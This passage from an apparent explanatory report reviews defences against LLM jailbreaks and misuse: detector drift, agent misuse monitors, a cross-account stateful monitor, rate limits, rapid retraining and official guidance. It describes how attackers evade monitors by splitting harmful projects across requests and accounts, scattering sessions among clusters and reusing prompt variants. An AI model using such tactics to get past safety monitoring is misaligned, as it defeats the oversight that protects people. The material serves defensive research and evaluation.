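Attacks also change over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, a detector trained on human-labelled data from the start of the study lost accuracy as new jailbreaks appeared. Developers train their models to resist known attacks, which pushes attackers towards methods that weren't in older detectors' training data. Retesting with last year's prompts would miss this decline, so the test set should also include recent attacks.

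### Monitoring conversations and accounts

All the layers discussed so far judge a single exchange or, at most, one conversation. An attacker can evade them by splitting a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. A monitor that follows a longer sequence of requests has more evidence, but it must detect the danger early enough to intervene.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* measures this timing on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). Each harmful transcript has a labelled "harm window" that begins when the agent first commits to a harmful action and ends when it achieves the attacker's goal. The benchmark checks whether the monitor's first flag falls within that window. A later flag may help an investigation but can't stop the attack.

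Detection also depends on what the monitor looks for. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.95 on harmful tasks split into parts and 0.99 on prompt injection. Monitors that looked for harmful content scored only 0.52 on prompt injection, probably because an injected instruction can look innocent.

If an attacker spreads the work over several accounts, even a perfect record of one conversation may not reveal it. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for this situation. It works in four steps:

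1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the conversation into a vector and assigns it to a cluster of similar conversations from other users.
3. If one request is suspicious enough, or several moderate scores accumulate in a cluster, the system selects the most suspicious related conversations.
4. A language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the current request.

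Suppose the system reviews any single request that scores above 0.8, and any cluster whose five highest scores total more than 2.5. Five conversations that each score 0.55 would not trigger a review separately, but they would as a cluster, because their scores total 2.75. These thresholds are invented, but the actual monitor combines the highest scores in the same way.

Brown and colleagues hid simulated cyberattack campaigns in harmless traffic, mostly from coding agents. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

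| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The monitor that compared accounts also caught campaigns about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. But its false-refusal rate of 1.47% is nearly 30 times the 0.050% that Anthropic measured for its probe cascade, though the two rates come from different traffic and concern different kinds of harm. At that rate, it would be safer to use the monitor's flags for review than for automatic refusal. Harmless conversations may outnumber attacks by far more than 100 to one in practice, and Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage narrowed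 as the volume of harmless traffic became very large.

Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found ways to scatter related sessions among several clusters, which delayed a review. They also found that ambiguous conversations could stay in the monitor's memory and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to address both problems.

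Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks. Attackers reused variants of the same prompt, even after changing accounts, and the monitor flagged these variants more often as related attempts accumulated. It stopped 82% of 644 sessions in which attackers tried to mislead it. Since the design changed during the exercise, these results don't measure the final version's detection rate.

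An earlier study, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), found that linking a user's separate conversations reduced misuse, but that attacks split into parts could often still get past the monitor. Attackers in this study could also use weaker models for some of the work, and a provider can't monitor requests sent to somebody else's model.

### Rate limits and rapid retraining

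A rate limit restricts how many requests an account can make in a given time. Its likely effect depends on how many attempts an attack needs. With a limit of 100 requests a day, a typical genetic search by Alotaibi and Ahmed, which uses 720 prompts, would take about a week on one account, while their rewriting attack, which uses 24, could be completed in a day. An attacker with more accounts could finish the genetic search sooner, which is another reason to look for related activity across accounts.

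The genetic search also used the probability that the model would begin with an agreeable phrase. A service that returns only text doesn't reveal this probability, so an attacker would need another way to measure progress or prompts optimised on another model. Returning only text does little against the rewriting attack, which needs only the replies.

Retraining a guard on a newly found attack can help quickly. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested several ways to learn from a few observed jailbreaks. The two most efficient were retraining a guard model and writing text-matching rules. With one example from each attack strategy, each method cut the success rate of further attacks using those strategies by a factor of more than 15.

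Altered versions of the attacks also succeeded less often with the methods in place than against the unprotected model. However, refusals of harmless WildChat requests generally rose, so each update must be checked again against the false-refusal budget. The 15-fold figure doesn't apply to attacks that nobody has noticed.

Human labelling can slow down a detector's retraining. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, the detector instead labelled new examples itself and retrained on them at regular intervals. This worked because attacks changed slowly enough for the detector to keep labelling them well. If attacks changed suddenly, the detector could mistake a new attack for harmless text, and self-training could then make it more confident in that mistake. Regularly having people label a sample of the examples would help catch such mistakes.

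*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production system that monitors live traffic for new jailbreak techniques and for kinds of harm that the guard's categories don't cover. Three AI agents work together to update the guard, but only after the system has confirmed a case. Waiting for confirmation slows the response but should reduce the chance of training on a false alarm.

### What official guidance recommends

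Defence in depth has broad official support. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), combining safeguards during training, at deployment and in later monitoring strengthens protection against misuse. The report is an international review of evidence by independent experts. It doesn't make specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian government's page on the update.

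The International AI Safety Report (2026), as described in Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, compares layered defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice may cover the holes in another. The comparison is helpful as long as the holes are in different places, but jailbreak detectors often miss the same attacks, and an attacker can search for a prompt that gets past all of them. Safeguards that act at different stages are more likely than several classifiers reading the same prompt to use different evidence.

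British guidance concentrates on evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* offers five principles that form a step-by-step plan. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute adds an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. This approach requires a developer to connect test results to a claim about risk, not just list the safeguards.

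The U.S. institute's guidelines are voluntary, and the 2025 version was a draft for public comment. They call for safeguards in proportion to a model's misuse risk and evidence that a safeguard works before anyone relies on it. They also advise developers to:

- consider repeating the red-team tests after adding a safeguard;
- leave a margin of safety, with a larger one for severe or uncertain risks;
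- use cheap automated monitoring first and human checks for what it finds;
- prepare for incidents, offer bounties for reported weaknesses, and change or delay a release if the risk remains too high.

The margin of safety matters because attackers keep learning after release, so a system that barely meets its target when tested may fail it a month later. The institute acknowledges that safeguards are often brittle and that few techniques exist to judge whether they are adequate under real conditions.

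### Many layers or one strong layer with monitoring

A second layer can protect against ordinary faults as well as new attacks. When a software error at Anthropic let text through after a classifier had flagged it, improving that classifier's detection wouldn't have helped. Layers also work well together when they have different strengths, as Prompt Guard and SelfDefend do on in-the-wild prompts and DrAttack.

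Every blocking layer adds some false refusals and needs maintenance. Almost as many attacks succeeded against Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack as against its guard model alone, but the full stack refused far more harmless prompts. A developer with that guard would have done better to improve it and monitor for the attacks it missed.

Compared with another blocking classifier, monitoring can use evidence from many conversations, and its threshold can be lower because a flag doesn't have to interrupt the user. But a company can't monitor people who run an open model on their own computers, and linking conversations across accounts creates a privacy risk. An attack that works on the first or second attempt may also leave too little evidence to detect.

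The choice of layers therefore depends largely on how many answers an attacker needs. If one answer could cause serious harm, detecting the misuse afterwards is too late, so a second blocking layer may be worth adding. A long cyberattack or weapons project needs many useful answers, which gives a monitor more chances to detect it and the provider time to close the accounts.

For most hosted services, a sensible starting point is one strong classifier that reads both the prompt and the answer, with monitoring across conversations. The developer should add another blocking layer only if it stops attacks that succeed against the assembled system and keeps false refusals within the budget. If removing a layer doesn't increase attack success in a test large enough to detect a difference, the developer should remove it and use its share of the false-refusal budget to set a stricter threshold on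 another layer.
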